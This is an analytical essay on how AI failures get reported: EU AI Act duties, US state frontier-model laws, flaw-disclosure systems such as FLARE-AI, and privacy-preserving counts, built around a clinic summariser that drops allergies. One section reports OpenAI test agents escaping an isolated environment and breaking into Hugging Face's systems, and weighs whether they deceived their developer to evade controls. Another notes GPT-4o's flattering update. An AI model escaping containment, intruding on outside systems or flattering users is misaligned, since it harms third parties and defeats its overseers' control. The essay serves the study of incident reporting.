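A company that joins a voluntary scheme can still choose which failures to mention. Supporters of a legal duty expect companies to leave out the most serious ones, because these could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. Voluntary disclosure can also penalise honest companies because, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says little.

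Experience in other industries supports part of this argument. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Aviation's voluntary, confidential reporting system has worked well, but a railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Manufacturers have also used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

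Legal duties produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device makers file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. That figure doesn't show how many failures they leave out. Data breach laws provide better evidence. Laws that made companies report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

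### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system in terms of seven choices. The table applies them to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents.

| Choice | Options | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, their employees, governments | Companies report to public authorities |
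| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, exposure to the hazard, a near miss, or harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The authority knows who is reporting |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | The company investigates and the authority can act |

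Few systems in the nine industries aim at both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their mistakes to someone who can punish them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) nevertheless gives Article 73 both goals, to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to make companies take responsibility. If Article 73 follows the usual pattern, it will do better at making companies take responsibility than at giving early warning.

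A duty also needs a precise threshold, or companies will exploit the gaps. When US rules were unclear about which safety defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. The EU's threshold may cause similar trouble, since *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that it is hard to judge consistently what counts as a serious incident.

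Mandatory systems usually cover only severe harm, so they exclude most of the incidents developers could learn from. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harm. The 200 clinics have about 520 allergy omissions a year. At 300 to one, fewer than two of these would hurt a patient, and any one clinic would have such a case about once a century. The clinics have about ten omissions a week, but a developer who learned only of those that caused harm would need nearly six years to collect ten cases.

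Wei and Heim therefore recommend voluntary channels alongside any mandate, and separate systems for people who know different things. They also cite a European poll of consumers who had problems with products. Of those who reported a problem, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Similarly, a clinic is most likely to report a failure to its software vendor, so a law that starts with that report would follow an existing habit.

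### Combining several kinds of report

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a similar combination in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents, as transport accident boards do.

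In the clinics, the vendor might have to report a patient's allergic reaction, while a nurse could choose to report an omission that the pharmacist caught. The investigators could connect cases from all ten vendors, as a neutral body could, but the law could also let them demand to know which model each product contains.

CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It wants one authority to set minimum requirements, which other agencies and organisations would adapt to their own fields. Without a single authority, AI reporting rules could overlap as they do in US cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

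CSET also suggests collecting technical and contextual data about incidents automatically. For a model on a clinic's server, this would mean adding telemetry, which the clinic couldn't refuse if the law required it. The rest of the proposal doesn't depend on automatic collection. Investigators could instead ask for an invented test case, or examine the records at the clinic after a serious incident.

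### Who must tell whom under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main reporting duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some systems in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the system's provider, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. For the clinics, the provider is normally the software vendor. Google or Alibaba would be the provider only of the model inside the product.

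The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of operators of high-risk systems. They must monitor the system as its instructions require and, where relevant, tell the provider what they find. An operator with reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. After a serious incident, the operator must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

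The provider must run a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on how its product performs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page. The purpose is to let providers improve their systems and correct faults in good time, as the European Commission's *Recital 155* page explains. This duty comes closest to what the clinics need because it isn't limited to serious harm. But the Act says only that operators "may" provide the data, and each vendor writes its own monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for these plans.

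Serious incidents have stricter rules. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider these deadlines, counted from when it or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

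The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

Suppose that the clinics' summariser is high-risk and that a patient given penicillin has to go to hospital. The draft guidance counts an illness that requires hospital treatment as serious harm, even if the AI system causes it indirectly, such as when an incorrect analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The clinic would have 24 hours to tell its vendor. If the vendor didn't answer within another 24 hours, the clinic would take on the vendor's reporting duties. A clinic that discovered the mistake on a Friday evening could easily have those duties by Sunday.

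If the pharmacist caught the omission, nobody would have to report a serious incident. Several such catches might still give the clinic reason to think the summariser presents a risk, but the clinic would then have to stop using it as well as report the problem. A clinic that relies on the summaries therefore has a strong motive not to conclude that there is a risk.

### Why the missing allergy may not count

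The summariser is probably not high-risk unless it is a medical device, because summarising hospital letters is not among the Act's listed uses. If it is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental-rights law, and the rules on medical devices cover injuries. The missing allergy would therefore fall outside Article 73 in either case. This is easy to miss because the draft guidance uses medical examples to explain indirect causes.

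Article 26 has no exception for medical devices. As worded, it would still require a clinic using a high-risk medical device to tell the vendor that a patient had been seriously harmed, even if the vendor did not have to report the harm under Article 73. But neither article requires the vendor to inform Google or Alibaba.

These duties are also some way off. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 26. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, according to the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to the Institute's *Article 73* page. But it depends on the postponed rules to define a high-risk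 system, so it presumably has no practical effect until December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator that keeps the same version of a local model for years could therefore stay outside the reporting rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a public clinic might lose the exemption while a private clinic kept it.

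### Who is responsible for a modified model

Modification often moves legal responsibility away from the original developer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A vendor that sells a summariser under its own name is the provider even if it never changed the model's weights. A clinic that downloads Gemma and builds its own high-risk tool would be both provider and operator, so it would have no outside provider to report to.

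The Omnibus requires the original provider of a repurposed system to give the new provider documentation and technical access, and to disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The rule applies to providers of complete systems, so it may not cover a developer that publishes only weights.

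Another part of Article 25 is more useful for open-weight models. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The Omnibus exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models, which include most models that write text. Google would therefore need a written agreement with a vendor that built a high-risk product on Gemma.

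In both cases, the law covers what the vendor needs from the developer but doesn't require the vendor to report failures to the developer. A written agreement could require this, but if Google tried to meet the requirement with standard licence terms, it still wouldn't know which vendors had accepted them.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Quantising a model or fine-tuning it on a few thousand letters uses far less, so a vendor that did this would not be the provider of a new model. The vendor would still be responsible for its product, and the original developer would remain the provider only of the original model.

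### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations for each parameter and each token. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a seventh of the threshold.

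Developers can show that they meet this duty by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. Among other measures, developers should make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report such incidents to them or to the authorities.

This channel would suit the clinics' reports, but the Code provides it only for models above the threshold. A company that must keep such a channel for its largest models could accept reports about its small ones through it at little extra cost. The company would need to ask which base model a product contains and how the vendor modified it. The law doesn't require the company to extend the channel to models as small as the clinics'.

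The AI Office will also receive some reports about high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, a company that supplies both the model and the system built on it generally reports to the AI Office, with exceptions that include medical devices. If Google sold a recruitment tool based on Gemma, it would report to the AI Office, while an independent vendor with a similar tool would report to a national authority. National authorities must notify the Commission, which the AI Office is part of, so reports of the same defect could reach the same institution. Officials could connect them only if the reports named the original model.

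### State laws and the attack on Hugging Face

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

All three laws define these incidents identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Four kinds of event count, and three of them require actual harm. The required harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no harm, but it must meet all of these conditions:

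- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour
- the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A missing allergy could cause bodily injury, but California's law counts bodily injury only when it results from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or from loss of control of such a model. Google trains frontier models, so the law applies to it, but it wouldn't have to report harm to a patient caused by Gemma. The clinic and its vendor would have no duty under these laws either.

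Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws may not cover even a major incident at a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with its usual safety filters turned off. The agents used a previously unknown software vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

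The attack had caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, so only the fourth kind of event could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack clearly qualified. The first condition was uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide that they had bypassed its restrictions, or had merely used every available means to complete the task. The second was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking skills, not deception. The third was the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was so far from a catastrophe.

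Arnold and Llerena conclude only that the duty was unclear, not that OpenAI had none. Later evidence may also favour reporting, since METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which makes it easier to argue that the event showed a greater risk of catastrophe. But a company has to decide whether to report before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require people to know things that a report is supposed to help them find out.

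A law for small models could easily repeat this mistake. If clinics had to report only faults in the original model, they would need to rule out the vendor's fine-tuning, the compression and the scanner as causes before they knew whether to report. Article 73 is better here because it requires a report once a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, and the causes can be investigated afterwards.

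The state laws also require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report more kinds of event, let agencies adjust the list, and give agencies powers to investigate. To limit the burden, they would allow most companies' reports to be periodic, with names removed and cases combined. Their proposal is meant for frontier developers, but combined reports would also suit the clinics' vendors. Each quarter, a vendor could report how many omissions its customers had found, in which version of its product, and which original model that version was built from.

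### Whether a duty to report requires monitoring

Article 73's deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an incident. If the law required nothing else, companies could comply most easily by not looking for incidents. Wei and Heim note that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which makes reporting requirements less useful. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena argue that a company has reason to assess less if it must report only what it finds in its own risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

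The AI Act deals with this by requiring operators of high-risk systems to monitor them and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. In this sense, an effective duty to report does create a duty to monitor. It doesn't have to create central surveillance, because the clinic does the monitoring and the Act doesn't require it to send the logs to the vendor or the model's developer. Authorities may still ask for the logs, since operators must cooperate with any action authorities take to enforce the Act.

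Six months of records would cover about 2,600 letters per clinic. If the logs included the letters and summaries, each clinic would have records of one or two missing allergies on average, and the 200 clinics would have about 260 in total. That would be plenty to find the cause, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare the cases.

Monitoring would be a much greater burden on small operators than reporting. Suppose each clinic had to compare ten randomly chosen summaries with the original letters every week. At five minutes each, this would take 50 minutes, and a clinic would find a missing allergy about once in four years. Few managers would think that worthwhile. Across 200 clinics, the same checks would find one case a week and take about 167 hours of staff time. For known faults, an automatic check that the vendor built once for all its customers would be far cheaper.

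Article 26 gives small operators no exemption from these duties. The Omnibus offers smaller companies simplified documentation and directs governments to consider their economic viability when setting penalties. The simplified documentation helps vendors more than clinics, which would benefit more from a single place to report. Wei and Heim describe one run by the US Coast Guard, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. A similar office for AI could take a short report from a clinic and work out whether the vendor, the medical-device regulator or the model's developer needed to know.

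## The case for reports from users and independent researchers

Reporting laws mostly leave companies to judge whether a failure is serious enough to report. Supporters of open reporting want the person who finds a failure (such as a nurse, a patient or an outside researcher) to decide what to disclose and to whom. They also want each report to reach every company whose products may have the same fault.

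Informal user reports have already worked at least once. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within about a week because users had posted so many examples online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was unusually easy to publicise because almost everyone could produce a funny or alarming example. At about the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. A missing line in a hospital letter is even less likely to attract wide attention online, so supporters want a more systematic way to report failures than social media.

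### Telling a pattern from noise

In ordinary software, one good bug report can be enough to find and fix a fault. AI models are expected to make some mistakes, so one wrong answer proves little. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but a report explaining how to get any email past it is valuable. The paper adds that some mistakes are unacceptable even once. A clinic might count leaving out a patient's allergy as one of these.

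Developers therefore usually need many reports of the same failure. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built a tool that groups short descriptions of failures by meaning. They tested it on a model that detects whether people in photographs are wearing glasses. Ten AI practitioners used the tool to find recurring errors, and retraining the model on more examples of those errors improved it. The method works only where users can understand the input and see the output, so a nurse who reads the summary but never opens the letter would have nothing to report.

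Dai and colleagues propose a permanent version of this for a single AI system and call it aggregated individual reporting. People affected by the system report bad experiences, and an administrator looks for patterns and acts on them. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity.

Dai and colleagues take the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System as their model. Its staff compare how often people report a side effect after a particular vaccine with how often they would expect such reports anyway. An unusually high number prompts an investigation. Reports to this system helped show that the heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards each complaint to the bank and requires a reply. Academics have found troubling trends in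 those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing them together.

Suppose one hospital writes 30% of the letters the clinics receive, and eight of the first ten reports of missing allergies involve its letters. If the fault were equally common in all letters and staff were equally likely to report it, the chance of eight or more would be about 0.16%. This would be good evidence that something about the hospital's letters causes the fault.

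The calculation changes if staff report some failures more readily than others. If a group makes up a share s of all cases, and people are r times as likely to report a failure in that group, its expected share of the reports is

rs / (rs + 1 − s)

If staff already distrust the hospital and are twice as likely to report mistakes in its letters, the hospital's expected share of reports rises from 30% to 46%. The chance that eight or more of ten reports are about its letters is then about 3%, so such a result is much weaker evidence.

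Repeated checks can also produce false alarms. If an administrator tests each week's new reports separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one in 20 weeks is 64%. In related work on fairness, Dai and co-authors use a sequential test, which limits the total risk however often the administrator checks the reports. The test assumes that no group is over-represented and raises an alarm when the reports make this implausible enough. It also requires an assumption about how much reporting rates can differ between groups.

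An administrator therefore needs to know who uses the system and what for, as well as who complains, which is a serious obstacle for small models. A vendor can ask its 20 clinics how many letters come from each hospital, but Google can't work out what share of all Gemma users summarise letters. One of Dai and colleagues' hypothetical examples avoids this problem by making a hospital system the administrator. Its staff and patients report errors by an AI note-taker, and the reports show a pattern of errors in visits about pregnancy complications. The hospitals tell the developer and give their own doctors temporary guidelines. A group of clinics could do the same without telling the developer anything about the letters that caused no trouble.

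Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI systems in June 2025, so the evidence comes from narrower projects. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, for example, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate number of these videos and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the findings led it to change its algorithm. Outside administrators also struggle to keep operating, because many depend on foundation grants.

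### Legal protection and a coordination centre

Researchers who deliberately look for faults may not know where to report them, and a company's terms may forbid the testing that found them. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises proposals from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. The 2025 paper adapts an established practice in software security, where researchers tell a company about a weakness and give it time to fix the problem before they publish.

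Researchers would use a standard report to identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name any policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. For example, instead of "the model sometimes omits allergies", they would write "the model omitted the allergy in 12 of 1,000 invented letters".

Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke the developer's published rules for testing. They would also accept anonymous reports and could pay rewards for flaws unrelated to security. A safe harbour probably matters less to someone who tests a downloaded copy of Gemma than to someone who tests a vendor's product, whose terms may prohibit reverse engineering. Google can't waive the vendor's terms, so the vendor would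 need to make the same promise. Neither promise would release a nurse from the duty to keep patients' information confidential.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would publish them after a delay, which it could extend to allow time for repairs. This would suit small models because the person who finds a fault in a vendor's product seldom knows who else uses the same model. But the center would also have difficulty finding this out because, as Longpre and Appel acknowledge, products often contain AI models without the public knowing.

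### FLARE-AI

Several of the same researchers have since built a working form, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and most asked for little information about the model beyond its name. Developers said they also needed to know the version and how the user had gained access to it. The researchers then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no clinics or hospitals.

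FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

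A nurse who wants to report a missing allergy that the pharmacist caught might enter the following in the core fields.

| Core field | The nurse's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An email address |
| System | The vendor's summariser, underlying model unknown |
| Type of flaw | No harm so far and no obvious malicious use, so a hazard |
| Description | "The summary left out a penicillin allergy listed in a table below the signature" |
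| Impact | Possible physical harm |
| Time | The date of the summary |

Longpre and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a report must identify the reporter. They include a reporter identifier among the required fields but also say that contact details are optional.

The nurse could add steps to reproduce the fault, attach files, rate the severity and say whether she plans to publish her findings. The most useful attachment would be an invented letter that triggers the same omission. The form then produces a file that people and software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system she selected. These can include developers, public databases such as the AI Incident Database, and organizations that coordinate software repairs, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The nurse chooses which recipients get the report, or downloads it and sends it herself.

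The second row is the weak point, because the form has no basis for suggesting Google if the nurse doesn't know that the summariser is based on Gemma. The vendor's support staff could fill in the missing name, but then the report would depend on the vendor's cooperation. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the question of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, although many small models are fine-tuned before they reach their users. FLARE-AI also isn't designed for legally required reports, so a clinic with a duty to report would have to do so separately.

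*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public demo of FLARE-AI on 1 July. At that time, the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, so even a perfectly completed form might not reach Google yet. In the small tests run so far, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found before. They complained about ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

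### What users of open models report in public

Many developers of open-weight models already maintain pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where users can publicly report problems as "issues". *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the issues on the official pages of DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen up to 23 April 2025. The study includes models far too large for a laptop and doesn't report small ones separately.

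Yu and colleagues started with 5,302 issues and searched them for words such as "error", "crash" and "incorrect", which left 2,176. Two researchers then removed feature requests, general questions, linked duplicates and problems from the developers' own training, leaving 1,180. After reading the full discussions, they confirmed 705 failures.

| What the user saw | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
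| The program crashed | 431 | 61.1% |
| The program ran but gave bad results | 239 | 33.9% |
| The program stopped responding | 19 | 2.7% |
| The program ran too slowly | 16 | 2.3% |

Most of the failures had causes outside the model. Yu and colleagues attributed 320 to the user's software or hardware, such as incompatible versions of two programs, and 181 to wrong settings or commands. Even among the 239 cases of bad results, 139 had these kinds of causes. A developer who receives a complaint about a local model's answers therefore has good reason to check the user's setup first.

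These figures cover only the failures that programmers bother to post on GitHub, so they don't show that 61% of all failures in local models are crashes. A crash is impossible to miss, and most of the bad results were nearly as obvious, with 94 cases of meaningless text and 46 of repetition. The missing allergy would probably never appear in such a collection. Few nurses use GitHub, the clinic couldn't post the letter publicly, and the vendor might not want customers to see the fault. The keyword search could also miss an issue titled "Summary leaves out allergies". Yu and colleagues removed linked duplicates, so their totals don't show how many people had each problem.

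Complaints about behaviour may become more common as the software improves. Bad results rose from 20.8% of failures in the original Qwen to 40.1% in Qwen2.5, and from 14.0% in Llama 2 to 29.4% in Llama 3. The change could also reflect a different mix of users, and all these models are now old. Even so, GitHub clearly works as a reporting channel for people who install models themselves, but people who use a model inside someone else's product need a different one.

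### False reports and missing reporters

An open channel also lets in mistaken and malicious reports. A vendor could invent failures in a rival's product, or an angry crowd could flood the system, as happens with hostile reviews of films and games. Dai and colleagues suggest checking a sample of reports and designing the form and any rewards to encourage honest ones. They accept that only a real system would show how well this works.

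Cattell and colleagues propose automated checks and an independent panel to settle disputes. The panel would protect both sides, since a reporter can pick examples that make a sound model look bad, and a company can dismiss a valid report by citing statistics that nobody else can verify. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, where participants submitted reports with statistical evidence and a panel ruled on disputes.

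Open weights make reports easier to check. A company can change a hosted model without notice, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a fault. Anyone with the right version of an open-weight model can rerun the reporter's test, though they may need to do so many times. Suppose the clinics' model omits the allergy for one in 100 letters that list it below the signature. A developer who tried one such letter would see nothing wrong 99% of the time and might reject an honest report. With 300 different invented letters like this, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the vendor had fine-tuned the model, the developer would also need the vendor's version.

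Missing reports are harder to deal with than false ones because there is nothing to check. People who speak the form's language, have time and expect companies to listen will report more often. The people least skilled at using AI, who overlook most failures, will report least. An administrator can correct for this only with outside information, such as a survey of people who did not report or a manual check of randomly selected summaries. Manual checks would reveal common errors that staff overlook, but seldom one as rare as the missing allergy.

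Selection bias is less of a problem for finding a fault than for measuring how common it is. Ten reports from unusually careful nurses can't show how often the model omits allergies, but one report with a reliable test case can prove that it does. The two kinds of reporting complement each other because researchers can use aggregated reports from ordinary users to identify possible faults, then confirm them with invented letters.

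### Private details in free text

The description is the most helpful part of a report, but also the part most likely to expose a patient. FLARE-AI's designers plan to scan the text automatically for personal information, replace the reporter's name with a coded identifier, and send less detail to public databases than to developers. A scan can catch a name or telephone number, but it may miss ordinary details that together identify a patient.

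Aggregated reporting worsens the privacy problem in one respect. An administrator can discover that a fault mostly affects one group only by asking reporters about age, sex, illness or whatever else defines the group. Each added detail makes more patterns detectable but also makes patients easier to identify. A hospital system could ask these questions more safely than an outside charity because it already has the information.

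The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended sending evidence of illegal images only to the proper authorities and filing a separate report with FLARE-AI that leaves out the sensitive material. A clinic could similarly keep the real letter and send an invented one to any number of companies.

### Whether a routing centre becomes a new central point

A Disclosure Coordination Center would hold a collection of unrepaired faults. Attackers would want to steal it, and companies would want to influence when the center published. If the center misjudged a report, it could delay a warning to everyone. But it would not amount to central surveillance, because it would receive only what people chose to send. It couldn't read the clinics' other letters or trace their daily use of the model.

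FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally. Reporters can create and download a report without identifying themselves, and the code is open, so another organisation could run its own copy. But a report sent to a dozen organisations is stored on a dozen sets of servers, and a court order or a break-in at any one of them could expose it.

A service that keeps no reports also can't detect that ten nurses have described the same omission, so somebody downstream has to collect and compare the reports. If each nurse chose different recipients, each recipient might see only two or three cases. As a compromise, the routing service could delete each report after forwarding it, while one public database kept a short, coded entry giving the product, the model if known, and the type of failure. Ten matching entries would be enough to prompt questions, and the full descriptions could stay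 with the developers and vendors who need them.

Access to the reports may also be unequal. Longpre and colleagues warn that large organisations will find it easier than small developers to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. In the clinics' case, Google could have software that sorts incoming reports automatically, while the vendor whose fine-tuning caused the fault might have only an email address. For small models, a routing service would need to deliver reports to that address as reliably as to Google's automated system.

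## Whether a failure can be found and explained without reading conversations

Supporters of the six positions disagree about how much data about a failure should leave the operator's machine. The answer depends on whether the developer wants to detect a fault or diagnose it. A number is sometimes enough to show that something is wrong, but an engineer with a hundred entries that read "allergy missing" may still not know why it happened or what to repair.

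*Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes how a financial company can estimate how often its app crashes by adding up noisy figures from customers' phones. The company doesn't receive the crash logs, which could contain sensitive details about the phones. The clinics could count missing allergies in much the same way, but someone would have to check for omissions, whereas a phone can register a crash automatically.

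### What a weekly count can reveal

Suppose for now that staff notice every missing allergy and record it under the same code. Once a week, each clinic answers the question "Did any summary leave out a drug allergy?" On average, the true answer would be "yes" for about 9.8 of the 200 clinics.

Suppose also that the clinics want each answer protected with ε = 1. If n clinics reply by randomised response, each giving its true answer with probability p, the estimated number of affected clinics has a standard deviation, or typical error, of

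√(n × p × (1 − p)) / (2p − 1), where p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, p is about 0.73. With Laplace noise on the exact total, the typical error is √2/ε.

| Clinics | Clinics with the fault in a week | Typical error, randomised response | Typical error, Laplace noise on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 20,000 | 976 | 136 | 1.4 |

With 200 clinics, randomised response hides the fault, but adding noise to the total leaves it visible. With 20,000 clinics, both methods work, because the number of affected clinics grows a hundredfold while the error of randomised response grows only tenfold. Randomising each answer in a different way would still not reveal the fault among 200 clinics. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives a method whose error is proportional to √n/ε, and *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) explains that the error of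 any such method must grow with √n.

The developer also needs a rule for when to investigate. With Laplace noise, it could investigate whenever the published count exceeded five, which would catch the fault in about 93% of weeks and produce a false alarm about once in 300 weeks. With randomised response and the same false-alarm rate, it would catch the fault in only about 3% of weeks.

These figures get much worse if staff overlook omissions. If they noticed only one in five, about two of the 200 clinics would answer "yes" in a typical week, and even Laplace noise would usually hide them. Among 20,000 clinics, about 199 would answer "yes", and randomised response would have a typical error of 136.

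Clinics that file the omission under different codes would weaken the count in the same way, and a fault that nobody has anticipated would have no code. A general category for "other serious errors" would catch some such faults. But if 30 clinics used it in an ordinary week, the number would vary by about five each week by chance, and a new fault that added two clinics would go unnoticed.

### A year of reports

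Weekly reports protect a letter better than they protect the clinic. A letter that appears in only one report has ε = 1, but a clinic that reports 52 times a year has a combined ε of 52, which is practically no protection. *Probabilistic Counters for Privacy Preserving Data Aggregation* (2020) describes these two levels of protection as event-level and user-level privacy, respectively.

Clinics that worry about their reputation could set a limit of ε = 1 for the whole year and divide it equally among their reports. Each report would record whether the fault had occurred since the previous one. The table assumes that Laplace noise is added to the total and that staff notice every omission.

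| Reports a year | Epsilon for each report | Clinics with the fault since the last report | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.02 | 9.8 | 74 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 39 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 96 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 185 | 1.4 |

Quarterly reports are the best compromise here. They would reveal the fault even if staff noticed only one omission in five, because about 24 clinics would still answer "yes". But the developer might not learn of the fault for three months, which is a long time when it could harm a patient.

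Dividing the count into categories makes it more useful but easier to lose in the noise. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts to set out what reports should contain about attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, often using other programs as tools. They recommend coded categories instead of free text, and warn that a rare combination of categories may identify someone or be lost in the noise. If the clinics divided their weekly total among the ten vendors, each vendor would have about one affected clinic, and the typical error in each count would be 1.4. The developer would know that a fault existed, but not whether one vendor's version was worse than the others.

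### Failures that raise no alert

Automatic alerts could replace some of the checking by staff, but they miss many failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and other public sources. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the failure through audits, manual reviews or users' complaints.

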